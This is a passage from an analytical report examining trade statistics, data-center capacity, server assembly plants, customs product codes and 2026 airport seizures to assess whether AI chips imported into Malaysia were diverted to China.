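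AMRO's figures imply that Malaysia added between 355 and 495 megawatts of data center capacity in 2025. In the middle row, the first four months' imports would have used most of that new capacity. The full year's imports would have needed around twice as much as the country added, and about as much as all of its data centers had by December.

Not all of the new capacity was for AI, either. If 80% of it was, there was room for 285 to 395 megawatts of AI servers, and the first four months' imports would still roughly fit. If half of it was, there was room for only 180 to 250 megawatts, and even the first four months' imports would not fit using the middle row's figures. The full-year total fits only under the most favorable assumptions, with nearly all of the new capacity going to AI.

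The estimate of $17 billion may also be too low. ING's *Taiwan's 2025 trade surplus nearly doubles amid AI-driven demand* (2026) reports that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia grew 89.6% in 2025. If the six monthly totals published in this section are typical, those exports came to about $39 billion for the year, roughly $18 billion more than in 2024. If computers accounted for the whole increase, computer exports were worth about $23 billion, and the machines would have needed around 1,200 megawatts in the middle case.

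The calculation therefore suggests that not all the imports were AI servers running in Malaysia that year, but it does not show what happened to the rest. Some of the goods may have been ordinary computers. Some servers may have been in storage because developers were still building the data centers for them, and anything that arrived in November or December was probably not yet running. Malaysia also has factories that import chips and parts and export finished servers. Some of the hardware may have gone to China.

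Diversion to China may not fully explain the surge either. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025 by every route combined. If Malaysia received 500,000 GPUs from Taiwan that year, at least 220,000 would still need another explanation. But Epoch AI's 90% range extends to 751,000, so this comparison cannot rule out very large-scale smuggling through Malaysia.

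Even if the imports had needed exactly as much power as Malaysia added, that would not have proved the trade legitimate either. Some of the new data halls could still have been empty, or full of servers from other countries, while the Taiwanese servers went to Shenzhen. Epoch AI notes that US prosecutors allege $510 million of diverted Super Micro servers reached China in April and May 2025. Even if all of them had passed through Malaysia in April, they would have made up less than a fifth of that month's $2.74 billion in imports, and nobody could have identified them from the total.

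Chinese companies could also use the chips without moving them. In June, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers. The Malaysian trade ministry said it was looking into the report. Chips used this way would count as part of the data center boom.

### What Malaysia recorded

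Malaysia's own statistics confirm the surge, but the amounts are smaller than those Taiwan reported. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin April 2025* (2025) lists imports from Taiwan of 11.1 billion ringgit in March and 13.6 billion in April, about twice the April 2024 figure. At the exchange rate that Law used, these are about $2.6 billion and $3.1 billion. Taiwan reported exports to Malaysia of $3.6 billion in March and, according to the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics April 2025* (2025), $4.2 billion in April. The mirror gap was about $1 billion in each month.

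Shipping times may explain part of the gap. The rest could come from goods that Malaysia attributed to another country of origin, or that passed through without entering its import totals. Imports from the United States more than doubled in April to 18.5 billion ringgit, and electronics made up nearly all of the increase. Some of these electronics may also have been AI servers, which would have left the data centers with even less room for servers from Taiwan.

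Malaysia's re-exports were 46% higher in April than a year earlier, an increase of about 10.6 billion ringgit ($2.4 billion), which makes it less likely that all the imported chips and servers stayed in the country. But Malaysia's total exports to China rose by only 2% and those to Hong Kong fell by 2%, while exports to the United States rose by 46% and those to Mexico by 146%. These figures make a large, openly declared trade in servers with China unlikely. They don't rule out smuggling, because a smuggler can declare a false destination or false contents. Chinese import records are a separate test because a smuggler in Malaysia does not fill them in.

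### Why imports jumped from month to month

The monthly figures fell from $1.12 billion in January to $627 million in February, then rose to $2.74 billion by April. One cause of the rise may have been the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips from 15 May. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis thought the rule could hurt the plans of data center operators in Johor. Buyers who expected to need a licence in late May had a good reason to take delivery in April.

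Tariffs gave companies another reason to hurry. In April, the United States paused its new "reciprocal" tariffs for 90 days. Taiwan's total exports rose by 29.9% that month, and its chief trade statistician, Beatrice Tsai, said that front-loading and rush orders were "evident across sectors" (Taipei Times, 2025). In Malaysia, this incentive applied mainly to goods that factories there were going to send on to the United States. Malaysia's imports from Taiwan grew far faster than Taiwan's total exports, so a general rush before tariffs cannot be the main explanation.

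Neither deadline explains January very well. Customers had probably ordered most of that month's servers before the Biden administration published the rule. Nvidia was also introducing its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and more expensive servers raise the value of exports even if the number shipped stays the same. Epoch AI dates the first B200 diversions in the Super Micro case to April, so the new chips were on the market by then.

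Large data centers also buy in bulk. At $34,000 per GPU, a single order for 20,000 GPUs is worth $680 million, more than February's figure. Delivering it a week late could move the entire amount into the next month. Such an order is hard to distinguish from front-loading without the delivery records. Smugglers also have the same reason as other buyers to buy before a deadline.

### After the rule was dropped

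The Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before it was due to take effect. If buyers had been rushing to beat it, exports should have fallen afterwards, and they did. The center's later reports, for May, June, September and October, give these totals for all goods:

| Month of 2025 | Taiwan's exports to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| March | $3.60 billion |
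| April | $4.24 billion |
| May | $2.61 billion |
| June | $2.51 billion |
| September | $3.05 billion |
| October | $3.51 billion |

The drop in May was 38%, but Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan fell only 14% from April. The Star's *Malaysia-Taiwan trade surges 36.8%* (2025) puts those imports at 60.5 billion ringgit for January to May, which leaves about 11.7 billion for May. Malaysia's drop was probably smaller because some shipments that left in April arrived in May.

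Based on the estimates used for the full-year total, computer exports averaged about $1.7 billion a month from March to June, and the same in September and October. Steady demand would produce this pattern if customers took some of their May and June deliveries early.

Front-loading explains the data from neighbouring countries less well. Taiwan's exports to the rest of Southeast Asia rose by about $1 billion in May, although the Diffusion Rule would have applied there too. These totals include all goods, so they may hide a fall in server exports. Still, a few large deliveries to Malaysia in April would explain the difference at least as well as front-loading does.

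In July 2025, the Malaysian research house MIDF thought cloud companies might rush to order AI chips before the Trump administration announced a replacement rule, TechNode Global reported. Washington was also reportedly drafting controls on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. From 14 July, Malaysia required a permit for every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

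The permit rule did not stop the growth in imports, since Taiwan's exports to Malaysia were higher in September and October than in June. If most of the chips had been leaving Malaysia openly for China, the new rule should have made that trade harder and reduced demand for imports, though smugglers already using false paperwork had less reason to care about another permit.

Taiwan's exports to other countries also surged in 2025. ING reports that exports to the United States grew by 78% and those to Mexico by 178%, about twice the growth rate for Malaysia. Taiwan was sending far more computer hardware to several countries, so rapid growth alone was a poor reason to single out Malaysia.

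## Server factories in Malaysia that import chips and export machines

Malaysia has factories that build servers for data centers abroad, so some of the hardware it imported in 2025 was exported again in finished servers. This could explain part of the gap between what the country imported and what its data centers had room for. American companies appear to buy most of what the factories make. But the factories' known output is small compared with the imports, and the public figures are not detailed enough to show whether any hardware is missing.

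### The plants in Johor

Some server factories solder components onto circuit boards as well as fitting modules into servers and servers into racks. According to Supermicro (2023), the last stage, rack integration, includes testing the whole system, so the customer only has to connect the rack to power, networking and cooling.

Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company that builds servers for large cloud companies, opened a rack integration plant in Johor in October 2023. It planned to open a circuit board plant there in 2024 (Wiwynn, 2023), and did so according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*, which relays a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News. The same article puts Super Micro's first shipments from its new Johor capacity at the end of 2024 and its output there at up to 5,000 racks a month.

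The figure of 5,000 racks a month almost certainly covers all of Super Micro's factories. The company gave the same number in November 2023 for its combined capacity in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia, and repeated it in a later announcement about expanding in Silicon Valley. AllMind's *SMCI Q1 2026 Earnings Call* gives a company-wide target of 6,000 racks a month. Johor could hardly have produced 5,000 by itself. If each rack held four servers with eight GPUs each, at the $34,000 per GPU used earlier, the plant would have shipped $65 billion of hardware a year, more than the $54 billion of goods of all kinds that Malaysia exported to the United States in 2025.

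Anyone who accepts the figure of 5,000 racks can use it to explain away almost any surge in imports. The plant's start date is also slightly uncertain. MarketBeat's *Super Micro Computer Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* lists the first shipments from Malaysia among the news in May 2025, so the plant may have contributed little to trade in the first months of that year.

### Where the machines go

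Wiwynn's revenue in 2025 was NT$951 billion, or about $30 billion. Customers in America accounted for 82%, those in Europe for 9% and those in Asia outside Taiwan for 5%, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). AI products brought in more than half. Three customers, which the company does not name, provided 96% of revenue, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

These shares have the same weakness as Nvidia's revenue table, because Wiwynn sorts revenue by customer location. Racks that an American cloud company installs in Johor could therefore count under America.

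Wiwynn's accounts also show that its Malaysian unit sold NT$81.8 billion (about $2.6 billion) of equipment to its Taiwanese parent in 2025, which was 99% of the unit's sales. The parent resells the equipment, and the racks probably go straight from Johor to data centers, even though nearly all of them are invoiced to Taiwan. About 41% of the parent's sales were to Wiwynn's American subsidiary, and roughly half were to customers outside the group. Less than 1% were to its units in Hong Kong and mainland China. The parent also sells goods from other factories, so these shares are only a rough guide to where Johor's output goes.

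Super Micro reports revenue by shipping destination. In the year to June 2025, the United States accounted for 59.4% and Thailand for 10.9%, while no other country reached 10%, according to edgar.tools' *Note 15. Segment Reporting*. In the most recent quarter covered by AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*, the American share had risen to 80%, and Asia's was 6%. Super Micro does not publish separate figures for Johor. Its managers have told investors that the new plants abroad are partly meant to serve regional demand, so Johor may well have a larger share of Asian customers than the company as a whole.

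Some machines built in Malaysia stay there. AMRO notes that Malaysia's large data centers import most of their integrated racks but get some from foreign manufacturers with local plants, such as Wiwynn and Super Micro. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL, one local buyer, reportedly moved an AI server order from Super Micro to Wiwynn, according to Lee and Li in *YTL Group turns to Wiwynn for AI data center orders*. Wiwynn has since published test results from its systems in YTL's data center.

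Malaysia's full-year export figures, like those for April, point mainly towards the United States. According to Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026), exports of all goods to the United States rose by 17% in 2025, to Mexico by 60%, to Hong Kong by 8% and to mainland China by less than 1%.

### How assembly distorts the figures

Suppose a factory in Johor imports $90 million of processor modules and boards and exports finished racks worth $100 million. The $10 million difference is realistic, since the server maker Wiwynn's costs other than staff and depreciation come to about 90% of its revenue. Every chip imported in this example is exported again, but the trade statistics can easily make it look as if some stayed in Malaysia.

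Adding the imports to the exports would count the chips twice, as with the $100 million order described earlier. The double counting gets worse when parts and machines cross the same border in opposite directions. In 2025, the United States exported $1.77 billion of computers and $0.80 billion of computer parts to Malaysia (Trading Economics, *United States Exports of machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers to Malaysia*). Malaysia exported $4.18 billion of computers and $1.59 billion of parts to the United States (Trading Economics, *Malaysia Exports of machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers to United States*). Some of this was probably the same hardware leaving the United States and returning.

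The goods may also change HS code in the factory. If the modules and boards enter as parts and leave inside computers, the parts statistics show $90 million of imports and no exports. An analyst looking only at parts would think the goods had disappeared, while one looking only at computers would see $100 million of exports with no apparent source.

Combining the two codes helps, but exports then exceed imports by $10 million. This difference is the value of the factory's work, and it could be mistaken for undeclared imports. The opposite mistake is to add the factory's whole $100 million output, as local production, to the $90 million of imports. This overstates supply by $90 million, and the excess looks like missing hardware.

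Malaysia's statistics office calculates "retained imports" by subtracting re-exports from total imports, so the figure depends on how customs officers classify the racks. If they decide that assembly has made the racks a Malaysian product, the racks count as domestic exports and the whole $90 million stays in retained imports, even if the chips are now in Texas. If they treat the racks as re-exports, the factory's retained imports come to minus $10 million.

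Malaysia's re-exports grew by 25% in 2025, to 366 billion ringgit ($86 billion), while its domestic exports grew by only 2%. Re-exports made up three-quarters of the increase in total exports. These figures cover all goods, so they do not show how much of the increase came from servers.

Retained imports rose by just 1%, or $2.7 billion, but retained electronics could have grown by much more, because imports of crude oil and petroleum products fell by $9.7 billion. The small overall rise therefore doesn't rule out billions of dollars' worth of new servers in Malaysian data centers.

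The official bulletin also appears to omit December from its row for January to December 2025. The row gives exports of 1,454 billion ringgit, down 3.7% from 2024, but the monthly figures add up to 1,607 billion, up 6.5%. Re-exports calculated from that row would be about 38 billion ringgit too low.

### A balance for 2025

A material balance compares everything that entered a country's supply of computers with everything that happened to it:

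imports + local production = exports + local installation + change in stock + unexplained remainder

Customs records give values rather than chip counts, so local production in this balance has to mean the value that factories add to the computers and parts already counted as imports. Counting chips would be ideal, and local production of Nvidia's processors would then be zero, because factories in Johor only assemble them into machines. The estimates below are in US dollars, at 4.28 ringgit to the dollar.

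TradeInt, which sells trade data, puts Malaysia's 2025 imports of computers, including servers and laptops, at $17.6 billion. Its total for all Malaysian imports is about 10% below the official one. If it missed the same share of computers, the true figure would be $19.5 billion. Official data make this range plausible. WTO's *Malaysia* reports that the country imported $5.5 billion of processing units, a category that includes most servers, in 2024. Imports of capital goods other than transport equipment, a category that should include servers, rose by $10.1 billion in 2025.

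Computer parts were worth another $4.3 billion in 2024. Imports of parts for all kinds of capital goods rose by $2.3 billion in 2025. If computer parts accounted for the whole rise, they reached $6.6 billion.

Local production was at least $0.3 billion, about 10% of the $2.6 billion that Wiwynn's Malaysian unit sold. The figure would be higher if the factories used memory, processors and power supplies imported under other codes, which the balance has not yet counted. If all of Wiwynn's inputs were imported under those codes, and Super Micro produced as much as Wiwynn, local production was $5.2 billion.

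**Exports.** Malaysia declared $5.8 billion of computers and parts exported to the United States. If the United States received 82% of Malaysia's exports of these goods, matching America's share of Wiwynn's revenue, the total was $7.0 billion. If it received 59%, matching its share of Super Micro's shipments, the total was $9.7 billion. Malaysia's exports of all goods to Mexico rose by $2.6 billion. Even if servers and parts made up the entire rise, exports to the two countries would total $8.4 billion, which is within this range.

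American import records provide a partial check on whether exporters invented shipments to America to hide diversion. The United States recorded $61.2 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *United States Imports from Malaysia of Electrical, electronic equipment*, while Malaysia recorded $54.4 billion of exports to the United States. If exporters had invented many billions of dollars of shipments, the American figure should have been lower than the Malaysian one. Goods of Malaysian origin that travelled through other countries probably explain some of the difference. A few hundred million dollars of false declarations would not be visible in totals this large.

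**Local installation.** If Malaysia added 495 megawatts of data center capacity in 2025, the top of the range given earlier, filling all of it with AI servers would require $9.4 billion of hardware, at the same price and power per GPU as before. If it added only 355 megawatts and used half for AI, it would need $3.4 billion. TradeInt lists the Malaysian unit of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as one of the country's top importers in 2025, with $5.1 billion. If most of those goods were servers for local data centers, the $3.4 billion estimate is too low. But TradeInt does not specify the goods, and its list may contain errors, since it ranks ByteDance above a company with a larger total.

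Homes and offices also bought ordinary computers. Laptop imports must have been below $3.9 billion in 2024, because they are not among the ten largest import products in the WTO's data. A reasonable guess for all ordinary computers is $1.0 billion to $3.9 billion.

**Change in stock.** Wiwynn's inventories rose by $1.6 billion worldwide in 2025. If the whole increase was in Malaysia, and two months' computer imports were also waiting for data centers to open, stocks there grew by $4.5 billion. The low estimate assumes no growth.

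| Malaysia, 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of computers | $17.6 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Imports of parts | $4.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Local production | $0.3 billion | $5.2 billion |
| **Total supply** | **$22.2 billion** | **$31.3 billion** |
| Exports | $7.0 billion | $9.7 billion |
| AI servers installed locally | $3.4 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Ordinary computers used locally | $1.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
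| Increase in stock | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| **Total uses** | **$11.4 billion** | **$27.5 billion** |

The unexplained remainder is therefore between minus $5 billion and plus $20 billion, with a midpoint of about $7 billion. A country cannot use more computers than it has, so a negative remainder means some of the estimates are wrong.

The balance is consistent with no diversion at all, and also with all 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 having gone to China through Malaysia, since at $34,000 each they would be worth $9.5 billion. The midpoint is therefore not an estimate of smuggling. Better export statistics would remove less than $3 billion of the uncertainty. Much more comes from what companies installed, stored or built from other components, which customs does not record.

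The factories narrow the gap described in the previous section only a little. Wiwynn's $2.6 billion equals about 15% of the value of Malaysia's computer imports, and Super Micro would have to produce several times that amount in Johor for the two companies to account for most of the trade.

### The same work in Mexico

Mexico also has factories that assemble servers from imported Asian parts, mainly for the United States. These factories are an obvious reason Taiwan's exports to Mexico grew even faster than its exports to Malaysia in 2025.

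Wiwynn has plants in Malaysia and Mexico but accounts for them differently. The Malaysian unit sells equipment to its parent, so its revenue includes the full price of the machines. The Mexican unit earns only a processing fee, NT$7.9 billion ($250 million) in 2025, from Wiwynn's American subsidiary. On revenue alone, the Malaysian plants look ten times as big as the Mexican one.

Wiwynn's Mexican plant probably handles far more hardware than its $250 million fee suggests. The company's American subsidiary sold roughly NT$760 billion of equipment, about $24 billion, and its Texas plant started production only in the fourth quarter. If half of that equipment went through Mexico, the Mexican plant handled $12 billion of hardware. Customs would still have recorded the full value, so an analyst who compared Mexico's server imports with its factories' revenue would find a large but false discrepancy.

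Malaysia's trade is harder to check than Mexico's. So much of Mexico's goes to one country that publishes detailed import data, while Malaysia's factories can ship to many places, including data centers a few miles away. The Malaysian factories' share of the trade is likely to grow, since Wiwynn approved another $200 million of capital for its Malaysian subsidiary in November 2026.

### When the factory is real but the buyer is dishonest

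Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, argued in February 2025 that the chip supply chain has strict safeguards. In BenarNews' *Malaysia challenges US suspicions about country as hub for banned AI chips*, he said that "everything is accounted for" and that Nvidia sells GPUs for AI servers only to approved vendors and vets the GPUs' use in servers.

This is a good reason to doubt that server factories are fronts for smugglers, but it is much weaker evidence about their customers. An approved vendor can build a server, test it and sell it to a company that lies about who will use it, as prosecutors allege happened to Dell and Super Micro in Singapore. The chips would be accounted for until the server left the factory or the vendor's warehouse.

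The risk of diversion depends heavily on who the customers are. In 2025, Wiwynn's sales to customers other than its three largest were only about $1.1 billion across all its factories. Its annual report gives the top three a smaller share than this implies, 78%, probably because it lists companies in the same group separately. Unless one of the three resold its servers, which seems unlikely for large cloud companies, there was little room for diversion through Wiwynn. Super Micro shipped about 40% of its products outside the United States in the year to June 2025, which includes the months of the alleged $510 million diversion to China. A rack from Super Micro's Johor plant therefore needs more evidence about the buyer than one from Wiwynn's, even if the two factories do identical work.

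## Product codes and shipment descriptions that point to the wrong goods

AI hardware has no product code of its own. Customs offices sort servers, GPU boards and bare chips under several HS codes that also cover gaming cards, motherboards and other ordinary goods. Two honest companies can also pick different codes for the same product. Shipment records are more specific because they describe the goods in words and sometimes name an Nvidia model, but whoever fills in the form can misdescribe the goods, by accident or on purpose.

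### Four codes for AI hardware

| HS code | What it covers | AI hardware | Ordinary goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | AI servers and racks | Other servers, PC motherboards with a processor |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some plug-in GPU cards | Video and gaming cards |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | GPU boards, AI machines without their processors | Motherboards without a processor, graphics modules |
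| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers sold as chips | GPU chips not yet on a board | PC processors, controllers for appliances |

Laptops have a separate code, 8471.30, but they get into the figures when an analyst searches the whole four-digit heading, 8471.

Even a full code covers very different goods. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection agreed in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, belongs under 8471.50. At the $34,000 per GPU used earlier, the rack would cost about $2.4 million. Four months later, the agency put a small PC motherboard with a built-in AMD processor under the same code, down to the tenth digit, in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026).

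The code also depends on how complete the goods are when they cross the border. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2002) ruled that a motherboard without its processor is only a part, so it goes under 8473.30. *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) applied the same reasoning to an AI accelerator from SambaNova. SambaNova was importing the chassis with its circuit boards, fans and power supplies, and planned to add the processors and memory afterwards. A company that ships machines this way may never declare a server.

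Officials can disagree about which code fits a product. In 2021, the company Atlas Power imported Nvidia boards for mining cryptocurrency, built around the same GA100 chip design as the A100, and US customs accepted 8473.30 for them. When Atlas went to court over a 25% tariff, both sides agreed on what the boards were, but government lawyers argued for 8543.90, a catch-all code for parts of electrical machines. They said Atlas's servers did nothing but mine cryptocurrency and so did not count as computers. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Court of International Trade rejected this argument and kept the boards under 8473.30, partly because the government's own expert had said that a user could install a different operating system. Atlas still had to pay the tariff because the boards did not qualify for the exemptions it had claimed.

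Practice may also differ between countries. In Britain, HMRC's *Information for ruling 600013700* (2025) puts a plug-in video card under 8471.80, while the American court put a plug-in GPU board under 8473.30. The British card records and plays video, so the two products are not quite comparable. Wove's *NVIDIA A100 Tensor Core GPU*, an entry in a commercial tariff lookup tool, lists the A100 under 8542.31 and suggests 8471.80 if it comes as a card for a server. The tool has no legal authority, but a small exporter could follow it in good faith.

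### Which code the Malaysian figures used

This uncertainty affects the best-known figures on Malaysia's 2025 import surge. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reported that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter. Tom's Hardware called the goods computer systems, but it credited its March figure of $1.87 billion to Lennart Heim, whose post gave the code as 84718, the first five digits of 8471.80.

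If that code is the right one, the $1.87 billion excludes both laptops and servers classified under 8471.50, the code Nvidia uses for its own servers. The goods could then be GPU boards that Taiwanese exporters consider "units" of a computer, which would make The Economist's description more accurate than Tom's Hardware's. But the $1.87 billion could also include ordinary cards, which fall under the same code.

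Tom's Hardware also looked up heading 8473, where Nvidia classifies its GPU cards. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under that heading were only $61 million in March, about 3% of the other figure. Those exports had quadrupled in a year, but anyone who searched only under 8473 would have missed nearly the whole surge.

### How two codes can create a false gap

Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends Malaysia $300 million of GPU boards and $200 million of servers in one month. Other companies send $10 million of gaming cards and $20 million of motherboards without processors. The factory declares the GPU boards as units, under 8471.80, and the Malaysian importer declares them as parts, under 8473.30. All the goods arrive, and freight costs nothing.

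| Code | Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | Malaysia's imports from Taiwan | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| 8471.80 | $310 million | $10 million | $300 million |
| 8473.30 | $20 million | $320 million | –$300 million |
| All three | $530 million | $530 million | $0 |

Combining codes 8471.80 and 8473.30 removes the apparent gaps between Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan. Under 8471.80 alone, 97% of the exports appear to be missing, while under 8473.30 alone, Malaysia appears to have imported 16 times as much as Taiwan sent.

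Pooling also makes real diversion harder to see. Suppose a broker diverts $30 million of the boards to Shenzhen, and freight and insurance add 5% to the value of everything that reaches Malaysia. Malaysia then records $525 million of imports against $530 million of exports, a gap of less than 1%, which is too small to prompt an investigation. If both companies had used 8471.80 for the boards, the gap under that code would have been $16 million, or 5%, which is still small but which an analyst would be more likely to notice.

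Unrelated errors can also cancel out in a pooled total, and goods in a code outside the pool, such as 8543.90, remain missing. Pooling only codes whose gaps are roughly equal and opposite, then checking whether the weights also match, is safer. Item counts are less reliable than weights. In the GB300 ruling, a Mexican factory imports 18 trays of processors and exports one finished rack, all under 8471.50, so 17 items seem to disappear.

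The GB300 ruling also found that the work in Mexico did not change the rack's origin, which remained Taiwan for tariff purposes. If US customs treats racks assembled in Malaysia the same way, mirror gaps like those in the $100 million example will be common.

### Shipments that name Nvidia models

Some countries' trade records list individual shipments, with the sender, the recipient, the value and a short description. INPACT, an investigative group that publishes on the site All Eyes on Wagner, searched such records and reported six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. It did not publish its search terms or say how many other records it rejected.

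According to INPACT, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent 8 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong in July 2024 and 16 more in October. Elb is reportedly a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a large Chinese electronics manufacturer. In February and March 2025, the Malaysian freight company United Despatch Agent sent two consignments by air to Chengdu Huo Feng Technology. Their labels read "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". INPACT could not identify the Malaysian supplier or find the Chengdu company.

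C4ADS, an American research group that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS 2026). It counted only chips that the records named explicitly. INPACT's shipments followed some of the same routes in the same period, so the two totals may overlap and should not be added.

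If the labels are accurate and the GPUs worked, a lawful explanation is hard to find, because the United States denied licences by default for sending chips this powerful to China. Most innocent explanations therefore involve mislabelled goods or GPUs that didn't work.

**Accessories and keyword matches.** A search for "H100" also finds Corsair's H100i, a liquid cooler for gaming PCs. A search for "A100" can find heat sinks, cables and test equipment made for the A100. Prices usually reveal such mistakes. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) documents 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. In an American court case described by The Wire China, a company bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, or $180,000 each. Each board can connect up to eight GPUs, so the price was $22,500 per GPU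 if the boards were full. A $200 item is very unlikely to be an H100, unless the sender has understated its value.

C4ADS's shipments were worth $268,000 on average, enough for about nine GPUs at $30,000 each. This is far too much for a typical box of cables, although a few expensive shipments could have raised the average. INPACT's text gives only the combined value of its six shipments. If that whole sum had been for Etron's 24 A100s, they would have averaged $26,750 each, so their actual average must have been lower. A lower price is consistent with working GPUs, but also with much cheaper goods.

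INPACT took "A100 GPU baseboard" to mean a single A100 card. But a baseboard is the larger board that holds several GPUs, so the label could describe eight A100s or an empty board. The shipment's price would probably settle the question.

The other Malaysian label combines the name of Nvidia's gaming brand, GeForce, with that of a data center chip, the H100. INPACT suspects that the sender was trying to disguise an H100. This is possible, but a sender trying to hide an H100 would probably have left "H100" off the form. A clerk's mistake seems at least as likely, and the goods could have been either GeForce products or H100s.

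**Repairs, returns and testing.** Many AI servers hold eight GPUs, so Etron's shipments of 8 and 16 would fill one and two servers. Faulty cards rarely come in exact multiples of eight. A customer would also normally return them to the supplier, and INPACT traces Vietnam's A100s to Nvidia's Singapore branch via Taiwan. Suzhou Etron could have wanted a few GPUs to test equipment it was making, but 24 is a lot for that. Even a genuine repair or test might have needed a US licence.

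US guidance says exporters should be suspicious of customers who bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or have no evident need for them (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*). GZERO Media describes an obvious example, a Mumbai drug company that reportedly sold more than 1,000 Dell servers with H100s to Russian companies. A drug maker might use servers for research, but it has no clear reason to sell a thousand of them.

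Etron is harder to judge because an electronics manufacturer has ordinary reasons, such as repairs, to send boards between its own offices. But repairs are a less likely explanation here because the group reportedly set up Elb to buy electronics and expand abroad. The Chengdu company looks more suspicious because INPACT could find nothing about it beyond its address. United Despatch Agent's involvement means little, since freight companies often appear as the exporter of their customers' goods.

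None of these explanations fits Etron's shipments well, so diversion seems most likely if the descriptions are correct. But INPACT's article includes no response from the companies and no serial numbers. Smugglers were interested in A100s at the time. In a separate case, US prosecutors say a scheme sent 400 of them to China between October 2024 and January 2025, Fortune (2026) reports.

C4ADS worded an earlier finding more cautiously. In 2024, while supporting a New York Times investigation, it said that a Vietnamese company "appeared to be importing" servers marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips and had also sent "similar server hardware" to Beijing. Similar servers can contain different chips, so that record is much weaker evidence than one that lists an H100 bound for China.

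If each GPU cost $30,000, C4ADS's 50 shipments would amount to about 450 GPUs, less than 0.1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, which is likely because a search for model names finds only shipments whose senders wrote them down.

### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

In 2026, Malaysian customs officers found two shipments whose senders had left the chips out of the description. Both were in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport, where goods can wait for an onward flight.

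| | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |
| Value, according to customs | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | RM49.5 million (about $12 million) |
| Value per server | About $180,000 | About $400,000 |
| Origin | An Asian country | An Asian country |
| Destination | Another Asian country | Another Asian country |

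The June value includes duties and taxes, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). At $34,000 per GPU, an eight-GPU server would cost $272,000, between the two averages. Both averages are plausible for AI servers and far too high for most other computers.

Customs alleges that the June sender used the false description to avoid detection and listed Malaysia as a transit stop to get around restrictions (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). It makes a similar allegation about the October shipment and suspects one syndicate of at least five attempts involving goods worth more than RM100 million in total, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June and October seizures alone add up to RM102 million, so the other cases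 may have been small.

An honest disagreement about product codes would not explain these shipments very well. SambaNova's chassis counted as a part because it had no processors, whereas customs says the seized servers contained advanced chips. Malaysia's permit rules also depend on the chips' technical specifications and apply in free trade zones. According to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), companies unsure whether they need a permit must submit an assessment form at least 30 days before shipping. A freight company might not have known the rules, but they were almost a year old by June.

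The misdeclaration is still an allegation, and customs had made no arrests in the October case when it announced the seizure. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident database, nevertheless presents the June allegation as fact.

Customs has said even less about where the servers were going. In October, the airport's customs director declined to give details of their origin or final destination, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The article mentions China only to explain why Malaysia introduced its permit rules, but a reader could easily mistake China for the destination. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* describes the destination only as an "undisclosed Asian country". Popular AI reports that officials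 have not named the chips' manufacturer or the buyer.

China is still the best guess for the servers' destination. Chinese buyers pay a premium for restricted chips, and a detour through Malaysia makes most sense if the servers could not lawfully go straight to their destination. But this is an inference from motive, and nothing customs has published about the shipments confirms it.

Searches of trade records would probably have missed both cargoes, because the descriptions contained no model name and a country's import totals often exclude goods in transit. The two shipments were worth about $25 million, nearly twice as much as the 50 shipments C4ADS found over three years combined. A shipping record that doesn't name an Nvidia model is therefore poor evidence that the shipment is legitimate.

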